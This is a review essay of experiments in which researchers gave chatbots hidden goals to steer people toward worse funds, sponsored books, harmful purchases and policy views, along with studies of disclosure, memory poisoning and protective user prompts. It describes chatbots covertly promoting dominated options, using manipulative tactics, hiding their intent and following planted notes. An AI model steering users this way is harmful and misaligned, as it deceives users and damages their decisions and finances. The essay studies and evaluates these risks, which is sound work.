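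Chatbots can get even basic facts wrong. ChatGPT and Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account with a limit of £20,000, according to a Guardian report cited in PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. In the FCA's survey, 32% wrongly believed that the UK's compensation scheme or financial ombudsman would cover them if they lost money on such advice, according to Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors*.

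A review led by Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, recommended that the regulator consider within three to six months whether to extend its rules to general-purpose AI models, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. Mills noted that a chatbot's personal recommendations can blur the line between general guidance, which the FCA treats more lightly, and regulated advice.

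## Experiments in which a steered chatbot changes investments and opinions

An audit can show that a chatbot's answer is biased, but not whether anyone acts on it. To test this, researchers have given chatbots a hidden goal, let people talk to them and recorded what the people chose afterwards. These experiments don't examine how assistants become biased, because the researchers add the bias themselves.

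### Two funds, one of them always worse

It is often hard to tell whether investment advice has made someone worse off. A person who moves into riskier shares after talking to a chatbot may lose money or do very well, and may have wanted the risk anyway. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem in an online experiment in April and May 2026 by offering people two funds that followed the same invented index and differed only in their fees. The fund with higher fees paid less whatever the market did. Economists call such a fund a dominated option.

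Fund A charged 2 units of the experiment's currency for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3%. On a purchase of 45 units, fund A puts 43 into the index and eventually pays out 91% of their value, or 39.13 units if the index doesn't move. Fund B puts in 39 and pays out 97%, or 37.83 units. The index multiplies both amounts by the same number, so fund B returns less whether the index rises or falls.

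For larger investments the order reverses, because the purchase fee matters less and the percentage matters more. The two funds pay the same when

0.91 × (x − 2) = 0.97 × (x − 6)

where x is the amount invested each time. This gives x ≈ 66.7. Someone who invests 100 units should therefore choose fund B, which leaves 91.18, and not fund A, which leaves 89.18.

In each of six periods, investors received 100 units and decided how much to put into the index. They saw the exact fees only afterwards, so they couldn't adjust the amount to suit a fund. Most of them then talked to an adviser before choosing a fund.

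In the main version, the adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave it the fees and the amount and told it to promote a randomly chosen fund, but supplied no arguments or tactics. Investors knew that they were talking to an AI system but not that it had been told which fund to promote. The researchers also asked the model separately, 1,000 times, which fund was better. It was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instruction and not from arithmetic errors.

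Promoting the worse fund didn't require a false statement either. The chatbot could tell someone investing 45 units that fund B takes only 3% at the end while fund A takes 9%, without mentioning that fund B's higher purchase fee costs more than the lower percentage saves.

### How many investors followed the advice

Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors and the others played advisers or banks. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

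| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one.

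These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people the chatbot swayed. If nobody moved away from the fund it promoted, it talked about 46% of those who would have chosen well into the worse fund (29.3 out of 63.7). It also persuaded about 65% of those who would have chosen badly to pick the better fund (23.5 out of 36.3). The researchers chose at random which fund the chatbot promoted, so chance determined whether its persuasiveness helped or misled an investor. Investors rated the two kinds of advice fairly similarly, with average satisfaction of 4.08 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

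People who invested at least 67 units per period scored higher on financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund without advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 48.4% of them chose the better one. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased advice.

That conclusion is plausible, but luck may explain much of the 87.7%. Fund B was the right choice for everyone in this group. It was the wrong choice for people who invested less, yet most of them also chose it, and only 28.1% chose correctly without advice. Many investors in both groups may have picked the fund with the lower percentage. Someone who is right for that reason has little basis for disagreeing when a chatbot argues for the other fund.

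The people who invested less also had the most to gain. Their success rate rose from 28.1% to 74.4% when the chatbot promoted the better fund.

### Human advisers and a chatbot with a bank behind it

The human advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. They swayed investors toward whichever fund they promoted, but less than the chatbot did. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one.

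Because amateurs are easy to outperform, Greubel and colleagues also recruited 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers. When these advisers promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors chose the better one. That is close to the chatbot's result, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a small, cheap model can outdo amateurs at selling the worse fund, but not that it can outdo professionals.

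Longer conversations don't explain the chatbot's advantage over human advisers, since most investors sent only one or a few messages to either. The chatbot mentioned fees somewhat more often (in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5% for humans), but neither this nor other differences in the type of argument explained the gap. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73, and these ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. The same model wrote and graded the advice, which is a slight weakness, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors may also have given advice more weight because it came from an AI.

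#### Telling investors that the bank had an interest

In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a service of the investor's bank. A participant played the bank and received a bonus if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew that their choice could earn the bank a bonus. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make them more sceptical, but the results hardly changed. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 90.0% of investors chose that fund, and when it promoted the worse one, 35.2% still chose the better fund.

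This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it looks. Investors did not learn which fund earned the bonus or how large it was, and the bank's interest matched theirs about half the time, so a suspicious investor couldn't be sure which way to correct. A notice such as "we earn a commission if you choose fund B" would have been much more informative. The estimate is also imprecise. With the worse fund, the difference between the two chatbots was 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so a protective effect of several points could have gone undetected.

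Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm's assistant should not recommend a product if another available one offers the same benefits and never pays less, unless the firm documents why the client is an exception. This rule would stop an assistant from promoting fund B to someone who invests 45 units. It wouldn't help the business owner in Microsoft's scenario, because a cryptocurrency that may double or halve in value does better than a savings account in some markets.

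### Google DeepMind's test of its own model

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each person gave an initial view on a subject in public policy, finance or health, learned more about it and then gave a final view.

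About a third of the participants learned from a chatbot with a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into a particular fund. The researchers told this chatbot not to invent information or deceive anyone. Another third talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Conversations with either chatbot had to last at least five turns. The rest turned over cards with written arguments, which were also slanted. In finance, for example, the cards gave three arguments for the promoted fund and three against the other.

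The study shows what a steered chatbot adds to a short biased text. Because the cards were slanted, it can't show how much a biased source influences people compared with a balanced one.

#### Results in finance

Participants in the finance task divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between two invented funds. In the American and British version, the safer fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one. The riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more.

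Akbulut and colleagues counted people who already favoured the promoted fund, or were undecided, as having a strengthened preference if they moved at least half of the remaining money into it. They counted people who initially favoured the other fund as having switched if they ended up with most of their money in the promoted one. The percentages in the table come from the study's counts.

| Outcome in finance | Slanted cards | Chatbot with hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
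|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened preference | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Invested a bonus in their final plan | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |

The study reports odds ratios. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. These odds were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.87, for the chatbot told to manipulate, and 153 ÷ 282, or 0.54, for the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share of people who switched was less than twice as high for the chatbot as for the cards, so the odds ratio doesn't mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

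The odds ratio for switching was 3.05 for the chatbot with only a hidden goal. The odds ratios for strengthened preferences were 3.53 with only a hidden goal and 4.76 with the manipulative tactics. The effects on actions were smaller. The odds ratios were 1.38 and 1.52 for investing the bonus, and 1.16 and 1.20 for asking to see an adviser, though the adviser results could be due to chance.

The bonus was the only part of the finance task that seemed to involve real money. American and British participants could keep an extra dollar or pound, or invest it in their own final plan with a chance of doubling or halving it. Someone who had ignored the chatbot's advice could still invest the bonus, so this choice measured confidence in the plan more than whether people followed the advice.

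There was no correct fund, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The finance results show that the chatbot influenced people's choices, while Greubel and colleagues' design also shows harm.

The chatbot with only a hidden goal is closer to the biased answers in Microsoft's scenarios. Its instructions prohibited deception, though that doesn't guarantee everything it wrote was true. It still got almost as many people to switch as the chatbot that was free to manipulate them.

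#### Weaker results in health

The health task offered pairs of invented supplements. For example, one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for most people but left some groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and gentler.

Here the chatbot told to manipulate got somewhat more people to switch than the cards did (odds ratio 1.42), but it didn't strengthen existing preferences any more often. The chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards at getting people to switch, and it strengthened preferences less often (odds ratio 0.73). Neither chatbot clearly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

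Much of the difference between health and finance seems to come from the cards, rather than from people resisting chatbots when their health is involved. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened the preferences of 57.7% of the people who could move in that direction, while the finance cards did this for only 16.8%. The manipulative chatbot did this for 58.7% in health and 49.1% in finance, so it had a much smaller lead over the cards in health.

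The chatbot got 55.1% of people to switch in health, compared with 65.1% in finance. Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects may have made those conversations less engaging.

The effects on public policy opinions fell between those in the other two areas. The odds ratios for changing sides were 1.83 with only a hidden goal and 2.10 with manipulative tactics. People who talked to either chatbot were also more likely to sign a petition, but not reliably more likely to donate.

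#### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. US and UK participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to sign a petition, seek advice or give up money in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

These comparisons show that people in the three countries differ in how readily they change an answer or part with a bonus. They do not show that the chatbot was more persuasive in one country than in another, because they pooled the different conditions. The finance task also used different funds in India. Still, most experiments on steered chatbots rely on Western participants, and these results are a good reason not to apply those experiments' exact figures elsewhere.

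#### Manipulative language and success

Akbulut and colleagues had an AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the responses from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the chatbot with only a hidden goal. The two chatbots were still about equally successful at changing people's views on policy.

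Individual cues did not consistently predict success either. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that blamed an outside group, or raised doubts about the people and institutions around the user, tended to change more. These are only correlations. The chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective. The cues were also hard to identify, and on a set of difficult examples the AI judge agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

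Even so, a provider probably couldn't detect steering by looking for aggressive language. More than 90% of the responses from the chatbot with only a hidden goal contained none of the eight cues.

### Shopping and personal problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tactics from a much smaller experiment with 233 people. Half of the experiment was about purchasing decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop, and the other half was about personal difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend.

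Each problem came with four options. One was designed to be the best, and the other three were harmful in different ways. Among fitness trackers, a harmful option might be available only for pre-order, cost more than the budget allowed, or look cheap but need a subscription. Harmful responses to personal problems included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality test results.

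In the purchasing problems, the two steered chatbots moved people to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. With the helpful chatbot, the rate was 35.8% according to the paper's summary and 28.3% according to its results. For personal problems, the rates were about 42% with the steered chatbots and 12.8% with the helpful one. The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, perhaps because they expect AI to be objective about numbers. Their data don't clearly support this. Even with the helpful chatbot, more people moved to a bad option in the purchasing problems than in the personal ones, so the purchasing problems may have been harder. Compared with the helpful chatbot, a hidden goal increased the share of people who moved to a bad option by about 26 to 33 percentage points for purchases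 and about 30 for personal problems.

The participants were also playing a shopper whose needs and budget the researchers had written, and nobody bought anything. Someone with a real $100 budget might look more carefully at a subscription that would exceed it.

### One-sided summaries above balanced search results

People who read the news are more likely to glance at an AI summary at the top of a search page than to argue with a chatbot for ten turns. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested such summaries on 2,004 American adults. The summaries covered public controversies about health, not news stories, but the experiment is a good test of bias through selection.

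Each participant saw an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It had twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from those results. The researchers had told GPT-4o to cover only the benefits or only the harms. For example, one summary of the raw milk page described possible protection against allergies and support for the immune system but left out the risks.

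Each summary contained only information that also appeared in the results below it, so it changed only what readers saw first and what stood out. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people's answers towards the side it favoured, on six-point scales, compared with the same page without a summary.

| Measure | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the subject | 0.38 | 0.40 |
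| Intention to use or consume it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

These shifts are modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for attitudes. But readers spent only a few minutes on the whole study, and the opposing arguments were on the same page. Two people who saw opposite summaries of the same results would differ by almost 0.8 points on average.

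Moving the summary from the top to the middle of the page weakened its effect on attitudes but made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject. But Xu and colleagues asked people how much they knew only after they had seen the page, so the page may have affected their answers.

Xu and colleagues imposed the slant in this study. Xia and colleagues found that ordinary browser summaries of news usually soften an article's slant, so Xu and colleagues' results apply to summaries that someone has steered or that happen to omit one side. A reader whose assistant favours one outlet would see a similar selection every morning, but the experiment tested only a single page, so it can't show whether the effects would add up or the reader would get used to them.

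Bias in the sources and bias in the instructions can also work together. *The Illusion of Choice* tested an assistant that retrieved documents, some of which the researchers had altered, and had instructions to reframe the evidence. In an artificial task with known correct answers, this reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. When AI agents made the decisions for people, accuracy fell by up to 28 points. These worst-case figures suggest that having a second AI system check the advice would offer only partial protection.

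### How far the results apply outside the experiments

Talking to a chatbot doesn't always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The chatbot had no hidden goal. People rated it as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. However, average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

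When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted to the user's view instead, and the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. This makes it more likely that the hidden instruction, and not just the experience of talking to an AI, produced the large effects in the other experiments. But the decisions also differed, because people know how generous they want to be, while few know which of two unfamiliar fee structures is cheaper.

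#### The money at stake

Greubel and colleagues paid investors according to their results, but the choice between the funds hardly affected the payment. Judging by the fees and the average growth of the index, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 45 units per period about 4 pence, and someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence. Total payments averaged £4.46, including a fixed £2.50. An investor who saw that the funds were similar might reasonably have followed the chatbot's recommendation.

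Akbulut and colleagues put one dollar or pound at stake in the American and British finance task, and neither Sabour and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues put any money at stake. People would presumably take more care with their savings, but how much more is uncertain, because real investors also neglect fees. Over 30 years, an extra fee of a fraction of a percentage point a year can take a substantial part of a pension, even though it looks as trivial as 4 pence.

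None of the experiments tested the kind of advice that ruins the business owner in Microsoft's scenario. Persuading someone to choose one of two similar funds is much easier than persuading them to put all of a company's reserves into cryptocurrency.

#### Invented products and existing plans

Invented funds and supplements keep earlier opinions out of the results, but they also leave participants with only the description and the advice to judge by. A parent asking about Roblox may have heard about it from other parents, and an investor may already own a fund and be reluctant to sell it. These people should be harder to persuade, but a newly released game or an obscure coin may be as unfamiliar as anything in these experiments.

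*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision closer to one its participants already faced. In the experiment, 400 South Koreans with workplace pensions divided an imaginary balance among eleven products. Each person then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could change their choices. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Most people moved part of the way towards the advice and kept much of their own plan.

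A choice between two funds can't show this kind of compromise, because an investor has to accept the advice or reject it. In many real decisions, people can follow advice partially. A business owner told to go "all in" might invest a third of the money, which would reduce the loss without preventing it.

#### Required conversations and missing second opinions

Participants who had a chatbot were required to use it. Greubel and colleagues' investors had to send at least one message, and Sabour and colleagues' participants had to continue for ten turns. Outside an experiment, many people would never have asked a chatbot, so the results are a poor estimate of how a steered assistant would affect the whole population, though they may be reasonable for people who do ask it for advice.

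Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study also could not easily get a second opinion, because they were not allowed to leave the browser window and no independent site had reviewed the invented funds. A real investor could compare fees on another website or ask a second chatbot the same question, but this would help only if they bothered to do it and the second source was sound. Even then it may not be enough, since Xu and colleagues found that a summary shifted opinions even with balancing information directly below it.

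#### What happens later

All of these experiments measured people's choices or views shortly after the conversation or the search page. Opinions about raw milk might return to where they were within a week. Ross, So and Lo found that corrected beliefs about finance lasted at least ten days, but those corrections used sound arguments, and the effect of a bad argument may not last as long once people hear the reply. For investments, it may not matter whether the effect fades, because someone who sets up a savings plan in the wrong fund keeps paying its fees long after forgetting the conversation.

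The effect could also be stronger outside the experiments. Participants used an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a parent may have used the same assistant every day for a year and found it reliable. The leading models of late 2026 may also be more persuasive than GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, which are much weaker.

#### Instructions much stronger than a planted note

The chatbots in these experiments had clear orders and useful information. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot had the exact amount each person was investing. Sabour and colleagues' chatbot had participants' personality scores and a points system that rewarded it for steering them to the target option. A provider, or a business that builds a product on someone else's model, could write instructions like these. The notes that Microsoft found were much vaguer and contained no instruction to change anyone's mind. An assistant with such a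 note might mention the company more often but still give a fair answer when the user asks about fees or risks.

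## Whether people notice steering, and whether disclosure protects them

Experiments from 2026 suggest that few people notice on their own that a chatbot has been steered. Disclosure means telling users that an answer comes from an AI, is sponsored or is meant to persuade them, and the experiments suggest that most kinds of it help less than one might expect.

### The sponsored-book experiment

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, and promised that they would receive it. For each person, the software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

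One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of the four, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but gave every book its normal catalogue description. For the other three, it wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book.

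These three groups differed in how open the chatbot was. In the basic version, it had to keep the sponsorship secret. In the labelled version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books. In the concealed version, the chatbot had to persuade people subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
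|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| The same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could be chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

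Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still got far more people to choose a sponsored book than the search page did. A company that feared complaints might accept the loss of persuasiveness.

### Why so few people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the chatbot had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of these picks that were sponsored, so someone who picked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

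With the basic persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. When those people picked the book they thought it was pushing, 80.1% of their picks were correct, which gives the overall 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179). When the chatbot hid its intent, the share of people who reported bias was not reliably higher than on the search page.

Only 39.9% reported bias in the labelled version, which seems odd because the researchers had warned everyone. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. The question may also have contributed, because someone who saw "Sponsored" beside a book might have considered it ordinary advertising and reported no bias. If so, the 35.1% understates how many people knew about the promotion.

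The chatbot's methods were also hard to spot. In the basic version, it wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and it often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. It rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more caveats and flat descriptions of the others. This is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control which tactics the models used, but it is consistent with omissions being hard to spot.

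Other studies found that people often miss this kind of influence. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose them. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant offered slanted suggestions while people wrote about social issues. Their views moved towards the assistant's, but most didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

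A planted note is much vaguer than these chatbots' instructions, so its effect would probably be even harder to notice, but it would presumably also change fewer decisions.

### What people did after learning the truth

Before revealing the sponsorship, the researchers offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those who had merely given in to it would have taken the cash more often.

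That is possible, and participants in all the groups were about equally confident that their book suited them. But roughly two-thirds of every group gave up a book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Many people may not have cared much about their choice, whether or not a chatbot had steered it.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. It fell by 1.2 points with the search page, which could be chance.

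Most people had already taken the dollar, so a five-point fall is a sizable share of those who hadn't. In the basic persuasion group, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them (17%) now switched to the cash, while five people switched the other way. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning, so they seem to have learned something new from the researchers' full explanation.

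### A warning of persuasive intent

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a much blunter warning. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Everyone knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

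The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

- The first group, of 509 people, saw no notice.
- The second, of 494, saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it saying that they were talking to an AI chatbot.
- The third, of 497, saw the same card with an added warning: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had to hide its goal. The banner repeated the warning.

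Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points with the warning. The warning roughly halved the chatbot's influence, reducing it by an estimated 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The researchers could rule out that the AI notice raised or lowered that influence by more than 3.7 points.

The AI notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no notice remembered seeing one. People who saw the warning were more likely to argue against the chatbot in their heads and to consider the conversation manipulative. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, but they weren't measurably angrier.

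The size of the effect warrants caution. Participants reported their own opinions, and someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, much longer than many people would spend on a notice they see every day. The warning might become less effective as people got used to it.

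A warning can also make people discount good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT had instructions to correct the misconception by arguing truthfully for the economists' view. Warnings that its training data favoured the opposing political party made it less persuasive. For someone with a mistaken belief about investing, a warning like this could do more harm than good.

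### What European law requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based their AI notice on Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after their experiment ended. The article requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI, but it doesn't prescribe a design for the notice.

Judging by this experiment, such a notice will do little to protect people from a steered chatbot, because they already know they are using a chatbot. A parent who opens ChatGPT to ask about a game learns nothing new from the notice. The experiment doesn't show whether labels help with posts in a social media feed that people may not recognise as AI-generated.

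The researchers think the EU's separate rules on political advertising could be a better model. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be identified as such and to name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to target people, it must also tell them the main reasons they are seeing the advertisement. These rules don't cover chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would need a way to check companies' disclosures, since a company could describe its instructions misleadingly.

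Salvi and colleagues suggest going further than disclosure by separating recommendations from a company's commercial goals, having outsiders audit system prompts, or restricting the persuasive techniques a shopping assistant may use.

### Why some notices worked better than others

| What people learned | Result without the notice | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which books were sponsored, and that the chatbot would promote some | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
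| That a bank would earn a bonus from one of two choices | 34.4% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one | 35.2% |
| That they were talking to an AI | Support rose by 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| That the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and what those were | Support rose by 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

Only the last notice clearly reduced the chatbot's influence. The bank notice, which Greubel and colleagues tested, didn't reveal which fund earned the bonus.

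It is harder to explain why the labels on the books did so little, since they identified the promoted product and the researchers had also warned people about the promotion. But the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, and instructing it to persuade added about 34 points. The labels and warning removed 5.7 of those points, or about 17%, but given the uncertainty, the reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 37%. By the same rough method, the warning of persuasive intent removed between 35% and 73% of the shift in opinion, so the two results may be closer than they look.

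The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about two weeks apart in separate studies, so comparing them is a little less reliable than comparing versions within a single study.

The warning of persuasive intent was probably still more effective than the label. One likely reason is that people saw the actual instructions, including the order to hide the goal, which is more alarming than a familiar label. In Salvi and colleagues' labelled version, the chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The decisions also differed. A reader loses nothing by accepting a sponsored book that looks good, so ignoring the label could be sensible, whereas someone with an opinion on tax policy has more reason to resist persuasion.

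A general warning of bias may not be enough. In the experiments with the slanted writing assistant, the researchers told people to be careful because the AI was biased. "Nothing helped," Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning was much more detailed, but they tested its parts only together, so they can't say whether the stated goal, the quoted instructions or the order to hide the goal made the difference.

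### Why disclosure fails when an outsider plants the bias

All of these notices depend on someone who knows about the bias and is willing or legally required to disclose it. When a company pays a shopping site to promote a book, the site knows which book to label. If a game publisher plants a note through a summary button, the assistant's provider hasn't sold a promotion and may not know the note exists. The publisher knows, but the trick works best if the parent doesn't find out.

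The parent would therefore see no "Sponsored" label, no statement of the publisher's interest and no warning that the answer is meant to persuade. The AI notice would still appear, but it would look the same on an unbiased answer. A parent used to seeing labels on advertisements might even assume that an unlabelled recommendation is independent.

Even without knowing who planted a note, a provider could help by showing which saved memories an answer used. If the parent saw that the assistant had used a note naming the publisher as an authority, they might remember never asking for it. This wouldn't help with a false claim on a web page, because the assistant would cite that page like any other.

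### What users can check for themselves

One check has worked very well in tests on models. *Just Ask for a Table* tried four short requests that a user could add to the question in the flight-booking test. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight over the cheaper one.

| Added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
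| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking the model to play an independent adviser worked worst. Some models seem to have treated this as role play and kept following the sponsor's instructions. Asking for a table worked best, but simply asking for the cheapest acceptable flight did nearly as well on the open models, so much of the benefit may come from giving the model a clear rule for choosing.

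This makes the request harder to adapt to the questions in Microsoft's scenarios. There is no equivalent of "cheapest" for the day's news. A parent could ask for a table of a game's chat settings, random purchases and parental controls, and the business owner could ask how many months of costs the reserves would cover if the investment halved in value. Both requests would make it harder to leave out important facts, but the flight test doesn't show how well they would work. The models in that test had been given both flights and their prices, whereas an assistant that relies only on the publisher's website may never find the missing facts. The researchers also didn't try the requests in their test with payday lenders, where a bad recommendation could do more damage.

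The tests involved no people, so they don't show how many users would think to make such a request. The study of 179 people that *LLMAdBench* describes gives a little reason for optimism. Its participants tended to deal with advertising by asking the chatbot for what they wanted rather than using a conventional disclosure panel.

Other checks have less direct evidence. The experiments on books and policies didn't involve saved memories, and Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online. The choice of a sensible check therefore depends mostly on where the bias comes from.

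Inspecting the assistant's saved memories is the most direct way to find a planted note, which the user can then delete. This won't reveal a sponsor's instructions in the system prompt or a false claim on the web. A planted note may also look harmless, especially if it only calls a certain website a reliable source. Asking the same question several times with memory switched off could show whether saved notes affect the answer.

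Asking for sources would help most in the news scenario, where a list of links to a single outlet would expose the problem. It helps less when the assistant cites an ordinary-looking Reddit thread in which someone has planted a comment. Users also have to open the links, because the public broadcasters' audit found that chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. Users also can't tell from a list of sources which pages the assistant ignored.

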